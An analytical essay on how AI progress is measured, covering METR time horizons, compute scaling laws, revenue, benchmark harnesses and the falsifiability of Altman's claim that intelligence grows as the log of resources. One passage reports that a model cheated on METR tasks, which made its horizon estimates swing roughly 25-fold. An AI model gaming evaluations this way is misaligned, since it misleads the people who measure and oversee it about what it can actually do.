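In METR's results of January 2026, GPT-4 has a time horizon of 3.5 minutes and GPT-5 has one of 214 minutes, about 61 times as long. The Epoch Capabilities Index rose by 24 points between the two models, from about 126 to 150. A 61-fold increase is 5.9 doublings, so each doubling of the horizon corresponded to about four index points. If that rate held in general, steady progress on the index would mean exponential growth in the horizon, and the index would be roughly the logarithm of the horizon, as Elo ratings are of Bradley-Terry strength.

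One reason to choose minutes is that their ratios show how much longer one task takes people than another. These ratios measure difficulty for a model only if a task that takes a person twice as long is harder for the model by some consistent amount. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) uses such a ratio to calculate that GPT-5 can do tasks 5,400 times "harder" than GPT-2 can, and puts "harder" in quotation marks.

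Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on METR's newer set of 228 tasks and results from 26 models. They estimated each task's difficulty for AI from which models solved it, then fitted a flexible curve relating that difficulty to the time humans take. The curve was close to a straight line in the logarithm of human time, but was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. They conclude that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

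Of the 5.9 doublings between GPT-4 and GPT-5, 3.1 lie in the flat stretch from 3.5 to 30 minutes, where longer tasks are barely harder for AI. The other 2.8 doublings probably account for most of the gain in ability. Nguyen and Fithian also found that their curve predicted success on withheld groups of tasks better than METR's straight line did, mainly for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

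Nguyen and Fithian's analysis also gives some support to METR's figures. Besides horizons, it produces an ability score for each model, based on its results on every task. When they rescaled these scores to match METR's horizons as closely as possible, the two sets were almost identical, with an R² of 0.996 on a logarithmic scale. METR's published numbers may therefore be better estimates of general ability at software tasks than of task length. That favours using the logarithm of the horizon as a metric, but both analyses assume a logistic curve, so their agreement can't establish that equal steps on this metric represent equal gains in ability.

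The scale also depends on whose time is measured. In one of METR's checks, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's code as the people who maintained it. Because this factor varies, switching from maintainers to contractors can change the ratios between task lengths as well as the unit. Two repairs that take maintainers 10 and 60 minutes could take contractors 180 and 300, so a sixfold difference would shrink to less than twofold.

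Outside software, the time a task takes people can be a poor guide to how hard it is for AI. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) values METR's measure as a common unit for very different tasks, and argues that the clear trend suggests it measures something real. But it also notes exceptions, such as simple spatial reasoning problems that AI finds hard, and tasks that would take people extremely long and AI very little time. Nguyen and Fithian cite two studies that found only a weak relation between human time and AI success, one on understanding video and one on a broad range of economically relevant tasks. A time horizon means little for such work, because a model's chance of success hardly depends on how long the task takes a person.

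### Reliability over many steps

A model can also reach a longer horizon by making fewer mistakes, without becoming able to solve harder problems. Ord describes METR's horizon as somewhat like a mean time between failures, the average time a machine runs between breakdowns.

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, the steps are independent, and one mistake ruins the task. The chance of finishing n steps is p multiplied by itself n times. Setting that equal to a success rate s and solving for n gives the horizon in steps:

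H = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Accuracy per step | Steps with a 50% chance of success | Steps with an 80% chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6.6 | 2.1 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

From one row to the next, accuracy rises by 9 percentage points, then 0.9, then 0.09, while the horizon grows about tenfold each time. At 99 per cent accuracy, the model makes one mistake every 100 steps on average, so its 50 per cent horizon of 69 steps is about 0.69 times the average number of steps between mistakes.

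Fogelson and colleagues compare two hypothetical software engineers to show why this matters. One checks a coding agent's work every few hours and wants it to be right at each check. The other wants to give the agent the longest task it can do with a tolerable risk of failure. As the agent improves, the first engineer will eventually stop noticing the improvement, but the second can keep benefiting indefinitely.

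METR's data don't quite fit the assumption that steps succeed or fail independently. If the chance of failure were constant at each step, the 80 per cent horizon would be 3.1 times shorter than the 50 per cent horizon, but it is four to six times shorter. Models would also complete tasks five times as long as the 50 per cent horizon only 3 per cent of the time, whereas the logistic curve gives about 20 per cent. Two likely reasons are that tasks of equal length vary widely in difficulty for models, as Kwa and colleagues note, and that models can notice and correct their mistakes.

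### Adding numbers for as long as possible

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested how long models can keep executing a plan when they are given both the plan and the knowledge it requires. Each model received a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model was given a word, looked up its number and added that number to a running total.

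All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But even the best of this group, the 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3, was more likely than not to have made a mistake within 15 turns. Larger models lasted considerably longer than smaller ones, and the benefit of size didn't seem to diminish. Sinha and colleagues did not fit a scaling law because they had at most four sizes from any one family.

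The models also became less accurate as the task went on, which the simple formula doesn't allow for. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with histories containing a chosen share of errors. Accuracy at turn 100 was lower when the history contained more errors, an effect they call self-conditioning. Larger models were just as susceptible, but versions of Qwen3 trained to reason before answering were not.

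In a separate test, the researchers gave the models many words at once and measured the longest list each model could add up correctly at least 80 per cent of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps, Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If the steps were independent, GPT-5 would have an accuracy of 99.990 per cent per step and Claude 4 Sonnet 99.948 per cent. A difference in accuracy of 0.04 percentage points would account for a fivefold difference in length.

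Sinha and colleagues conclude that tests of short tasks give an illusion of diminishing returns. Under their formula, each doubling of the horizon takes a smaller gain in accuracy than the last. Accuracy has to rise from 50 per cent for a horizon of one step to 71 per cent for two, 84 for four, 92 for eight and 96 for sixteen. Both the shrinking accuracy gains and the growing horizon are real, so calling the diminishing returns an illusion is fair only if task length is what the user cares about.

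The running-total task also shows that a long horizon need not indicate intelligence. A pocket calculator can add thousands of numbers without a mistake, so its horizon on this task is far longer than that of any model in the study. The researchers say that doing better at their task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work, which involves many possible actions and often several correct plans.

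METR's tasks are a better test because the longer ones usually require more skill as well as more steps. Kwa and colleagues examined failed attempts by a version of GPT-4 and by o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. In 12 of its 31 failures, GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work, but o1 did so in 2 of 32. Reasoning errors were about equally common in both sets, although o1's failures came from harder tasks. So the longer horizon seems to reflect both better recovery from mistakes and better reasoning, and the horizon alone can't separate the two.

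Ord's objection applies even to a model with an infinite time horizon. Such a model might still be poor at learning from experience or at original thinking, and another model might solve much harder problems with much less compute.

### The horizon as a function of compute

METR plots its horizons against release dates, so the exponential trend combines the effects of more compute and better methods. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, tried to isolate the effect of training compute by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The researchers fitted

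ln(h) = constant + 0.454 · ln(C)

where h is the horizon and C is training compute. Ten times the compute then multiplies the horizon by about 2.8, and doubling the horizon takes about 4.6 times the compute. Returns in minutes follow a power law, while returns in doublings of the horizon are logarithmic, at 1.5 doublings for each tenfold increase.

At that rate, going from GPT-4's horizon to GPT-5's with unchanged methods would take about 8,600 times the compute. Epoch's ability estimates for Llama models imply a lower range, 190 to 6,300 times, but the evidence behind both figures is thin. Whitfill and colleagues had 30 data points and inferred most of the horizons from other benchmarks. They measured the Llama models on METR's tasks directly, though less carefully than METR normally does.

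The trend also showed signs of flattening. The largest models fell below the fitted line, possibly because Meta had trained every size of Llama on the same text, which left the biggest ones short of data. After Whitfill and colleagues corrected for this, the line explained 95 per cent of the variation within model families, up from 91 per cent. A curve that flattens explained 97 per cent. If the flattening is real, each tenfold increase in compute adds fewer doublings than the last, and returns are less than logarithmic even when measured in doublings.

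Fogelson and colleagues give a theoretical argument for a much slower rate. When errors are rare, the horizon in steps is roughly inversely proportional to the error rate. If the error rate falls with loss, and loss falls as in Hoffmann's scaling law, doubling the horizon takes about 90 times the compute, rather than 4.6 times. The difference may arise because Hoffmann's exponent doesn't apply to these models or tasks, or because scale improves planning or error correction faster than it improves the prediction of individual tokens. Extra inference compute seems to help less than extra training compute. Fogelson and colleagues cite earlier work by Ord that found sharply diminishing returns to inference compute on METR's horizon.

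Forecasts also depend on whether the horizon is plotted against date or compute. Whitfill and colleagues assume that developers find better methods mainly by running experiments, which also take compute. Under that assumption, if compute grows half as fast, so does the logarithm of the horizon. From OpenAI's projections of its spending, they estimated that models would reach a 50 per cent horizon of one month in 2033, whereas simply extending the trend gave 2029. Their model rules out a feedback loop in which AI researchers speed up progress without more compute.

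### Running out of long tasks

A metric measured in minutes has no upper limit, but researchers can only test models on tasks up to some maximum length. When a model solves most of the long tasks, there are too few failures to estimate the task length at which it succeeds 50 per cent of the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* states that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

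The uncertainty was already large below that level. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved an estimate of about 14.5 hours to about 8 or 20. Testing longer tasks would help, but METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on one 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000.

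Changing the tasks can also change the measured gap between existing models. When METR (2026) switched to the larger task set in January, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent. This multiplied the ratio of GPT-5's horizon to GPT-4's by 2.4 or 3.6, depending on the GPT-4 version, although the models were the same. In March METR (2026) reported that correcting a statistical mistake had lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent and older models' by less. It said its results were becoming more sensitive to such choices as models approached the limit of its tasks.

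Cheating has an even larger effect. In June 2026 METR's estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were about 11, 71 or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated. The highest figure is about 25 times the lowest, a gap of 4.6 doublings, compared with 5.9 doublings between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Scoring a cheating attempt as a failure assumes the model couldn't do the task honestly, which may be wrong, while scoring it as a success gives credit for work the model didn't do. Because the estimates depend so heavily on this choice, they can't show whether returns to compute were speeding up or slowing down.

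Even a good supply of long tasks might not extend the scale. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why difficulty should keep rising steadily with the time humans need beyond the current range. Lee adds that METR's tasks are well defined and easy to check, while projects that take weeks often have changing goals, involve other people and produce results whose quality people dispute.

### Wages and graded professional work

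Task length can be converted into money by multiplying it by an hourly wage. At $50 an hour, a task at GPT-4's horizon costs about $3 of labour and one at GPT-5's costs about $178. The ratio is still 61, because a fixed wage only changes the unit.

The wages a model replaces depend on the cost of running it and checking its work, as well as on its horizon. Suppose a model has an even chance of completing a task that would cost $178 in wages, and each attempt costs $5 to run and $30 to check. An employer saves $89 on average and spends $35, for a net gain of $54. If checking costs $100 instead, the employer loses $16 per attempt and won't use the model, so it replaces no wages even though its capability is unchanged.

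Grading models on professional work tests more directly whether they can do paid jobs. The best-known example is GDPval, which OpenAI introduced in 2025. It contains tasks from 44 occupations, and experienced professionals compare a model's finished work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. The score is the share of comparisons the model wins or ties.

Despite its name, GDPval reports a win percentage, not a dollar value, so its score saturates as it approaches 100%. Converting wins into odds would remove that ceiling, but we would again have to choose between odds and their logarithm.

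Someone could try to express the results in dollars by weighting each occupation by its total pay. If a model matched the experts on half the tasks from an occupation that pays $10 billion a year, it would get credit for $5 billion. This assumes the tasks represent the whole job, including the parts that are hard to write down as tasks. It also assumes wages stay the same. If a cheap model translated as well as professionals, translators' pay would probably fall, and the same model would then get credit for less.

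### Revenue and price

If revenue is the metric, researchers don't have to choose tasks and weights, because customers decide what a model is worth to them. Fogelson and colleagues call revenue "a singularly important metric", since developers can keep multiplying their spending on compute only if revenue grows fast enough to justify it. They add that researchers still need to work out how revenue grows with compute. That relationship may matter more to investors than anything about intelligence.

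Revenue is a seriously flawed measure of capability, however, because it equals price times quantity, and both depend on competitors. Suppose a model saves a customer $100 on each task and costs the developer $2 to run. With no rival, the developer can charge nearly $100. If a rival then offers a model that saves $90 and sells it for its running cost of $2, the customer gains $88 by using the rival's model, so the first developer can charge at most $12. Its price has fallen by about 88 per cent, although its model still saves customers just as much. Under strong competition, price depends on a model's running cost and its advantage over the next best model.

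Falling prices have a similar effect. Altman says that the price of a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year. A developer selling the same capability at that falling price would need use to grow tenfold each year to keep its revenue constant. If use grew only fivefold, revenue would halve, even though the model was doing five times as much work.

Demand also varies between capabilities. A model that solves an important problem in pure mathematics may bring in less money than one that drafts routine emails a little faster, because far more people need emails. A model brings in no revenue until customers use it, and they may first have to reorganise their work, connect it to private data and satisfy regulators, so revenue can lag years behind capability. A developer may also restrict its most capable model for safety reasons, or keep it for its own research.

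These problems can make revenue too high or too low as an estimate of value. Customers often gain more from a model than they pay, and revenue leaves out the difference. But early sales may reflect hopes about what a model will do, and customers may cancel when it disappoints them.

A plot of revenue against compute would also mix two effects, since more compute may produce better models that earn more, and companies that earn more can buy more compute. To separate these effects, a developer could offer similar groups of customers models trained with different amounts of compute and record how much each group would pay. If every tenfold increase in compute added $10 a month to what customers would pay, returns in dollars would be logarithmic for those customers at that time, though a competitor's cheaper model could change the result the following month.

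## What counts as resources

A claim of logarithmic returns also needs a definition of the resource, the R in the formula. Altman puts training compute, data and inference compute under one logarithm. But *Three Observations* gives no rule for combining them, and different rules imply different returns to the same spending.

### Adding inputs or multiplying them

The two simplest ways to combine the inputs are to add them or to multiply them. Suppose training a model takes 1,000 units of compute (T) and running it on a task takes 10 units (I).

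| Change | Rise in log₁₀(T + I) | Rise in log₁₀(T × I) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the inference compute | 0.04 | 1 |
| Ten times the training compute | 1.00 | 1 |
| Ten times both | 1 | 2 |

If intelligence grows as the log of training compute plus inference compute, one unit of inference compute always replaces one unit of training compute. Training uses far more compute than any single task, so a model that reasoned ten times as long would gain almost nothing. The success of reasoning models is evidence against this rule.

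If resources are measured as the product of training compute T and inference compute I, the log of that product is log T + log I, so only proportional changes matter. A developer can then cut training compute tenfold without loss by raising inference compute tenfold. Moving from 1,000 units of training compute and 10 of inference compute to 100 of each leaves the product at 10,000, although total compute falls from 1,010 units to 200. This trade-off can't hold without limit, because a barely trained model would then match the best one if given enough inference compute. A more flexible version weights each input separately, but the claim must then specify a slope for each.

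Neither adding nor multiplying works well for data. Tokens can't be added to FLOP without a conversion rate. Multiplying data by compute counts data twice, because doubling the text used to train a given model also doubles the training compute.

Inference compute is ambiguous too. It could mean the total used to serve all customers or the amount used per task. The claim presumably concerns compute per task, because total compute rises with the number of customers even if the model becomes no more intelligent. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, lists several ways to use compute on a task, including repeated attempts, longer deliberation, search over partial solutions and checking of answers. A tenfold increase may help more in some of these uses than in others.

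### Trading training for inference

The Hex data that Neumann and Gros reanalysed came from an experiment that directly measured the trade-off between training compute and search. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 AlphaZero models on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. Between random and perfect play, ten times the training compute added about 500 Elo points. Every model in those tests searched a tree of 64 nodes before each move. Jones then varied the search from 1 to 512 nodes, using models saved at different stages of training on the largest board.

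For each tenfold increase in training compute, a model needed about 15 times less compute during play to keep the same rating. A weighted product of training and inference compute implies this kind of constant exchange rate between multiples. Since the base-10 logarithm of 15 is 1.18, inference compute has about 0.85 times the weight of training compute, so ten times the search raises the rating about as much as seven times the training.

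Even in Hex, training compute and search compute can replace each other only within limits. A search can't have fewer than one node, nobody can beat perfect play, and each saved model's rating followed an S-curve as its search grew. Jones was surprised that the two replaced each other so easily. He suggests that a search during play only has to improve one decision, while training has to improve decisions in every position the model might meet.

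For language models, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, fitted one formula to 106 models with 5 million to 901 million parameters. They extended Hoffmann's equation for loss with a term for the number of attempts, k:

L(N, D, k) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β + G / k^γ

L is now the negative logarithm of the chance that at least one of the k attempts is right, averaged over questions. In this formula, extra attempts shrink only the last term. Inference compute can partly make up for a small model or too little data, but the other terms remain however many attempts the model makes. The formula therefore matches neither the log of a sum nor the log of a product. (It is an approximation, since a model with any chance of success would eventually succeed if it could try forever.)

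A smaller model uses less compute per attempt, so it can make more attempts with the same inference compute. Suppose a model solves a question in 20 per cent of attempts and a model half its size does so in 12 per cent. Two attempts by the smaller model use about as much compute as one by the larger, and at least one of the two succeeds 23 per cent of the time. Roberts and colleagues found that once they counted inference, the best use of a given amount of training compute was a much smaller model trained on far more text than the customary 20 tokens per parameter. They then trained such models and confirmed that these did better.

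Two developers with equal training budgets should therefore build different models if one expects a single attempt per question and the other expects hundreds. However, the evidence comes from small models on simple tasks. Counting a question as solved when any attempt is right assumes there is a way to recognise the right answer. Automated tests can often do this for code, but there may be no such check for an essay.

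*Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) analyzes a theoretical setting in which another model chooses among the attempts. In that setting, more attempts help more than extra training if the judge is good and the task is easy enough, but the advantage shrinks as the task gets harder. The amount of inference that can replace a given amount of training then varies from task to task, so no single rule for combining the two would suit a broad measure of intelligence.

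### Parallel agents

Developers can also use inference compute to run many agents at once. In a sequel to his essay on AI charts, Naam argues that agents are one more input with diminishing returns. Adding agents gets through a list of problems faster, he says, but does much less to raise the difficulty of the problems a system can solve. He discusses OpenAI's announced solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics, for which about 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours, or roughly a century of agent time. We can't tell from a single run how much the last 9,000 agents contributed.

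The number of agents is a poor measure of resources. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), the number of tokens grew with the square of the number of agents, so eight agents would use about 64 times as many tokens as one. Accuracy rose at first, then fell as agents repeated or contradicted one another. For one Llama model, accuracy in logical reasoning fell from the start and was 27 per cent lower with eight agents than with one. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) found that two agents made as different as possible outperformed 16 identical ones. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) reports that coordination helps less when a single agent already performs well.

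Coding agents had better results in *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026), which uses a system that deals with conflicting edits as they arise instead of leaving them until the end. As the maximum number of agents rose from two to eight, the cost of working on 16 software projects rose from $199 to $292 and then $429, but each percentage point of score still cost $5 to $6. The paper concludes that returns were proportional and not diminishing.

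That range of costs is too wide to establish the shape of the returns. Each budget is about 1.47 times the one before, so logarithmic returns would produce two equal gains. Scores of 39, 56 and 73 per cent would fit that pattern and still cost between $5 and $6 a point. Software projects may also suit parallel work because agents can write different parts separately. This is consistent with Naam's distinction between doing more work and solving harder problems.

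### Physical and effective compute

Researchers measure training compute either as physical compute, the number of operations performed, or as effective compute, which also accounts for better algorithms and data. If new methods reach the same score as older ones with a third of the operations, each operation with the new methods counts as three in effective compute.

Suppose an index rises 30 points in two years while physical compute grows fivefold a year, or 25-fold in total. The base-10 logarithm of 25 is about 1.4, so the index gained about 21 points per tenfold increase in compute. The table repeats the calculation for other definitions of the resource. The first row uses Fogelson and colleagues' estimate that a dollar buys 36% more compute each year.

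| Resource | Growth over two years | Index points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Dollars spent on compute | 14-fold | 27 |
| Physical compute | 25-fold | 21 |
| Effective compute, methods improving 3-fold a year | 225-fold | 13 |
| Effective compute, methods improving 10-fold a year | 2,500-fold | 9 |
| Effective compute, methods improving 60-fold a year | 90,000-fold | 6 |

All five rows describe the same models and scores. A forecaster who applied the 21-point slope to growth in effective compute would predict far too much progress.

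Published estimates of how fast methods improve cover this whole range. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues used about 230 models from 2012 to 2023 and a scaling law in which parameters and data become more effective every year. They found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, a nearly threefold improvement a year. Their 90 per cent interval runs from 2 to 22 months, or from 64-fold down to 1.5-fold a year. An earlier version, from March 2024, gave a narrower interval of 5 to 14 months. Extended over 2014 to 2023, the central estimate implies a gain of about 22,000-fold, but they did not observe a gain that large in their data. The study covers only pretraining.

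The sixtyfold figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. The analysis tracked the smallest amount of training compute used to reach each of a series of score levels on the Artificial Analysis index between 2023 and 2025. The median decline was 16-fold a year and a weighted average was 57-fold, but the rates for individual levels ranged from twofold to nearly 30,000-fold. The analyst's overall guess was 20-fold a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200.

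In the discussion below *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic argued that the result depended on two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. The analyst recalculated without them and got 44-fold instead of 57-fold, with the median unchanged, and the critic withdrew the objection. The critic still considered the method unreliable because its results varied so much, and thought that some of the newer models' scores might come from training aimed at the benchmarks.

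These high estimates concern catch-up, meaning the resources developers need to reach a level that someone has already reached. A later developer knows the level is attainable and can train a small model on the outputs of the large one that got there first. This reduces the resources needed for an old capability, but it doesn't let the leading developer reach a new one with the same compute. The last row of the table therefore shows the result of applying a catch-up rate to the frontier.

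Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50, but says the evidence is poor. It also questions whether one multiplier can describe the gains. In an experiment it discusses, a modern transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than an LSTM, an older type of network, at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. If the advantage depends on scale, a new method has no single conversion rate from physical to effective compute.

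Effective compute, the physical compute that older methods would have needed to match a new model, can also make the claim circular. If returns were logarithmic with the older methods, and a new model's effective compute is calculated from its score, then its score and effective compute must fall on the same logarithmic curve. To avoid this, researchers have to estimate the gain from better methods on one set of tests and check the curve on another.

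### Experiments and frontier comparisons

The cleanest way to measure returns to compute is for one developer to train a family of models with the same methods and data sources, varying only the amount of compute. A comparison of successive frontier models also includes the effects of other changes. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, for example, OpenAI changed the training data, algorithms, post-training and use of inference compute, so the difference in their scores reflects all of these.

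Researchers can seldom afford large experiments. In the comparison with LSTMs, they trained those networks on less than 10¹⁷ FLOP and extrapolated the results to 10²³. Holding the method fixed can also put the largest model at a disadvantage, since a method that works well at one scale may not be the best at another.

Outsiders often lack the compute figures they need to compare frontier models. Epoch AI says that training compute is often unknown and that public data on post-training compute is especially scarce. MIRI's analysis left out OpenAI's o1 because there was no good estimate of its compute, although o1 might have reached Grok 3's level first and with less compute. Including it could have made the measured decline at that level less steep.

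Some developers of closed models disclose enough for a rough calculation of training compute. For example, Exame reported in 2026 that Microsoft trained MAI-2 Base on 16,000 Nvidia processors for 38 days. If we assume that each processor averaged 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, the run took about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The true figure could easily be twice or half as large, and this estimate leaves out post-training.

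### Fixing the harness

A benchmark score depends on the harness as well as on the model and its training compute. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, where the score depends on how few actions a system needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results from two harnesses, published on the same day. The Standard harness gives every developer's model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward notes it selects. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

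| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

Astra's best score rose from 62.7 to 99.9 per cent with no additional training compute. It scored higher in the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to none than in the Standard harness with maximum effort.

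OpenAI had found a similar effect with an earlier model in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent while it produced about a sixth as many output tokens. The official harness had discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, so Sol had to keep working out each game again. OpenAI made this measurement itself, but ARC Prize's later results for Astra are consistent with it.

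Comparing models across harnesses exaggerates progress. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that a widely repeated comparison, Astra's 99.9 per cent against Sol's 7.8 per cent, used the Provider Adapter for Astra and the Standard harness for Sol. With both on the Standard harness, the gap shrinks from 92 percentage points to 55. ARC Prize now reports results from both harnesses, because the Standard harness allows a fair comparison between developers while the Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. Either harness could support a claim about returns if every model on the curve used it.

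### Dollars per task

Inputs that have no common physical unit can be combined by measuring them in dollars. If training costs F, the model completes n tasks and each task costs c to run, the full cost per task is F/n + c. Training's share of that cost depends on how much people use the model. A $100 million training run adds $100 to the cost of each task if the model does a million of them, and ten cents if it does a billion.

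Usage also determines whether spending more on training and less on each task saves money. Suppose Jones's exchange rate held for a commercial model, so that spending $100 million on training instead of $10 million cut the running cost from $1.50 to $0.10 a task at the same level of performance. Spending the extra $90 million would lower the total cost only if the model were used for more than about 64 million tasks.

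Measured cost can be a misleading measure of input. In ARC Prize's results for the Standard harness, the run with maximum reasoning effort cost the least of the six reported and scored the highest. The run with no reasoning effort cost almost twice as much and scored 27.5 points lower. This is probably because a model that understands a game finishes it in fewer turns, which makes the final cost partly a result of capability. A curve fitted to these figures would suggest that spending more makes the model worse. A better test would set several budgets in advance and record the best score within each.

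The choice of which costs to count matters even more in comparisons with people. ARC Prize paid its human testers $115 for a session of about nine games, or $12.78 per game before bonuses. It also estimated that electricity equal to the energy used by a tester's brain would cost 0.067 cents per game. On a logarithmic axis, these two costs for the same human performance are more than four factors of ten apart.

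## What would make the claim testable

Even if everyone counted resources in FLOP, Altman's claim would still lack a metric for intelligence. Without one, no series of improvements, fast or slow, could show the claim is wrong.

### Why no rising curve can refute it

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The claim names no metric, so any scale that ranks the models correctly is a permissible reading of it.
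2. For any curve that rises with resources, some order-preserving scale makes the curve logarithmic, as the argument from relabelling showed.
3. Therefore no rising curve can contradict the claim.

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in the 1930s that a scientific theory must rule out some possible observations, and that the more it rules out, the more content it has. A claim that ten times the compute adds 20 points on a particular test rules out a gain of 5 points. Altman's sentence is compatible with a gain of either 5 or 50 points.

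The physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out in 1906 that experimenters always test a hypothesis together with auxiliary assumptions, such as that their instruments work. If the prediction fails, at least one of these statements is false, but logic alone doesn't identify which. Scaling research has the same problem. Whitfill and colleagues found that the largest Llama 3.1 models fell below the trend they had fitted, suspected a shortage of training data, and corrected for it. Popper accepted such explanations if they could be tested independently, and this one can be, by training a model of the same size on more text.

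Duhem pointed out that when a prediction fails, a claim's defenders can blame an auxiliary assumption, such as the reliability of the data or the instruments. Researchers can at least check that assumption. A missing metric is a worse problem, because until someone chooses how to measure intelligence, the claim of logarithmic returns makes no prediction that could fail.

None of this makes the claim false. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, criticise a related hypothesis on similar grounds, but point out that a property can exist before anyone can measure it, as temperature did before the thermometer.

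### Three defences

A defender could say that the claim is shorthand for the scaling laws for loss, which Altman cites as the basis for his prediction. Those laws are testable because, as Rushing and Gomez-Lavin note, loss could stop falling or follow a curve other than a power law. They call the laws the weak scaling hypothesis and give a range of 0.1 to 0.35 for the exponent. Kaplan's exponent for compute is 0.05, so on a strict reading their version of the hypothesis has already failed and needs a wider range.

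But the scaling laws support Altman's formula only if someone specifies how to convert loss into intelligence. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) defines accuracy as 1 divided by the loss. Under Kaplan's formula, returns measured this way follow a power law. They are exactly logarithmic only if intelligence is defined as the logarithm of that accuracy.

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin consider the weak hypothesis uninteresting unless lower loss brings new abilities. People care about the strong scaling hypothesis, that new abilities emerge unexpectedly as loss falls, but Rushing and Gomez-Lavin think nobody can falsify it until its supporters predict which abilities will appear and when. Altman's sentence treats these important abilities as if they were as predictable as loss, but the evidence for the loss laws doesn't show that they are.

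The claim can also be defended as testable because it implies that more resources never make a model worse, and a fall in performance would show up on any order-preserving scale. However, linear returns, power laws and S-curves all imply the same thing, so a successful prediction would not favour a logarithm over them. Defenders can also easily protect the prediction from counterexamples. Fogelson and colleagues assume that performance never falls as compute rises, because a developer can discard a worse model and keep the earlier one. That assumption is sensible for their purposes, but it makes the prediction true by convention.

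A plateau is harder to explain away, because a logarithm keeps rising. When Zhang and colleagues applied their method to frontier models, they found a clear pattern of gains from extra training compute on graduate-level science questions, but no such pattern on two sets of mathematics problems. Those models came from different developers, so a defender of the claim could still blame differences in the developers' methods. This is Duhem's problem again, and the only way to limit it is to say beforehand what has to stay the same.

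The third defence is that loose claims can guide research. Popper himself gave the example of atomism, which philosophers discussed for about two thousand years before scientists could test it. The idea that scaling would improve AI has also been a fruitful guide to research. Forethought suggests that it impressed people such as Amodei and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, because there was so much room to increase spending, even though each improvement was expensive.

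This is a good defence of the claim as a hunch. But Altman also uses the claim to argue that exponentially growing investment has no reason to stop soon, and an investor needs to know how large the next gain will be and what it will cost, which they can't work out from a hunch.

### Altman's two claims together

In *Three Observations*, Altman claims that intelligence is the logarithm of resources and that value is super-exponential in intelligence. An investor can observe resources and, with difficulty, value. Nobody can observe intelligence until it has a scale, and choosing a different scale can shift curvature from one relationship to the other.

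Suppose that ten times the resources R always bring ten times the value.

| Scale for intelligence | Returns from resources to intelligence | Returns from intelligence to value |
|---|---|---|
| log₁₀(R) | Logarithmic | Exponential |
| Square root of R | Diminishing, but faster than logarithmic | Increasing, as the square |
| R | Proportional | Proportional |
| R² | Increasing | Diminishing, as the square root |

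All four rows describe the same company with the same accounts. An optimist could cite the exponential in the first row and a pessimist could cite the logarithm beside it, while agreeing on all the financial figures. Only the combined curve, from resources to value, is observable.

OpenAI has published a rough version of that curve. *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026), by the company's chief financial officer, reports OpenAI's computing capacity, measured by the electrical power it draws, alongside its annualised revenue.

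| Year | Computing capacity | Annualised revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 gigawatts | $2 billion |
| 2024 | 0.6 gigawatts | $6 billion |
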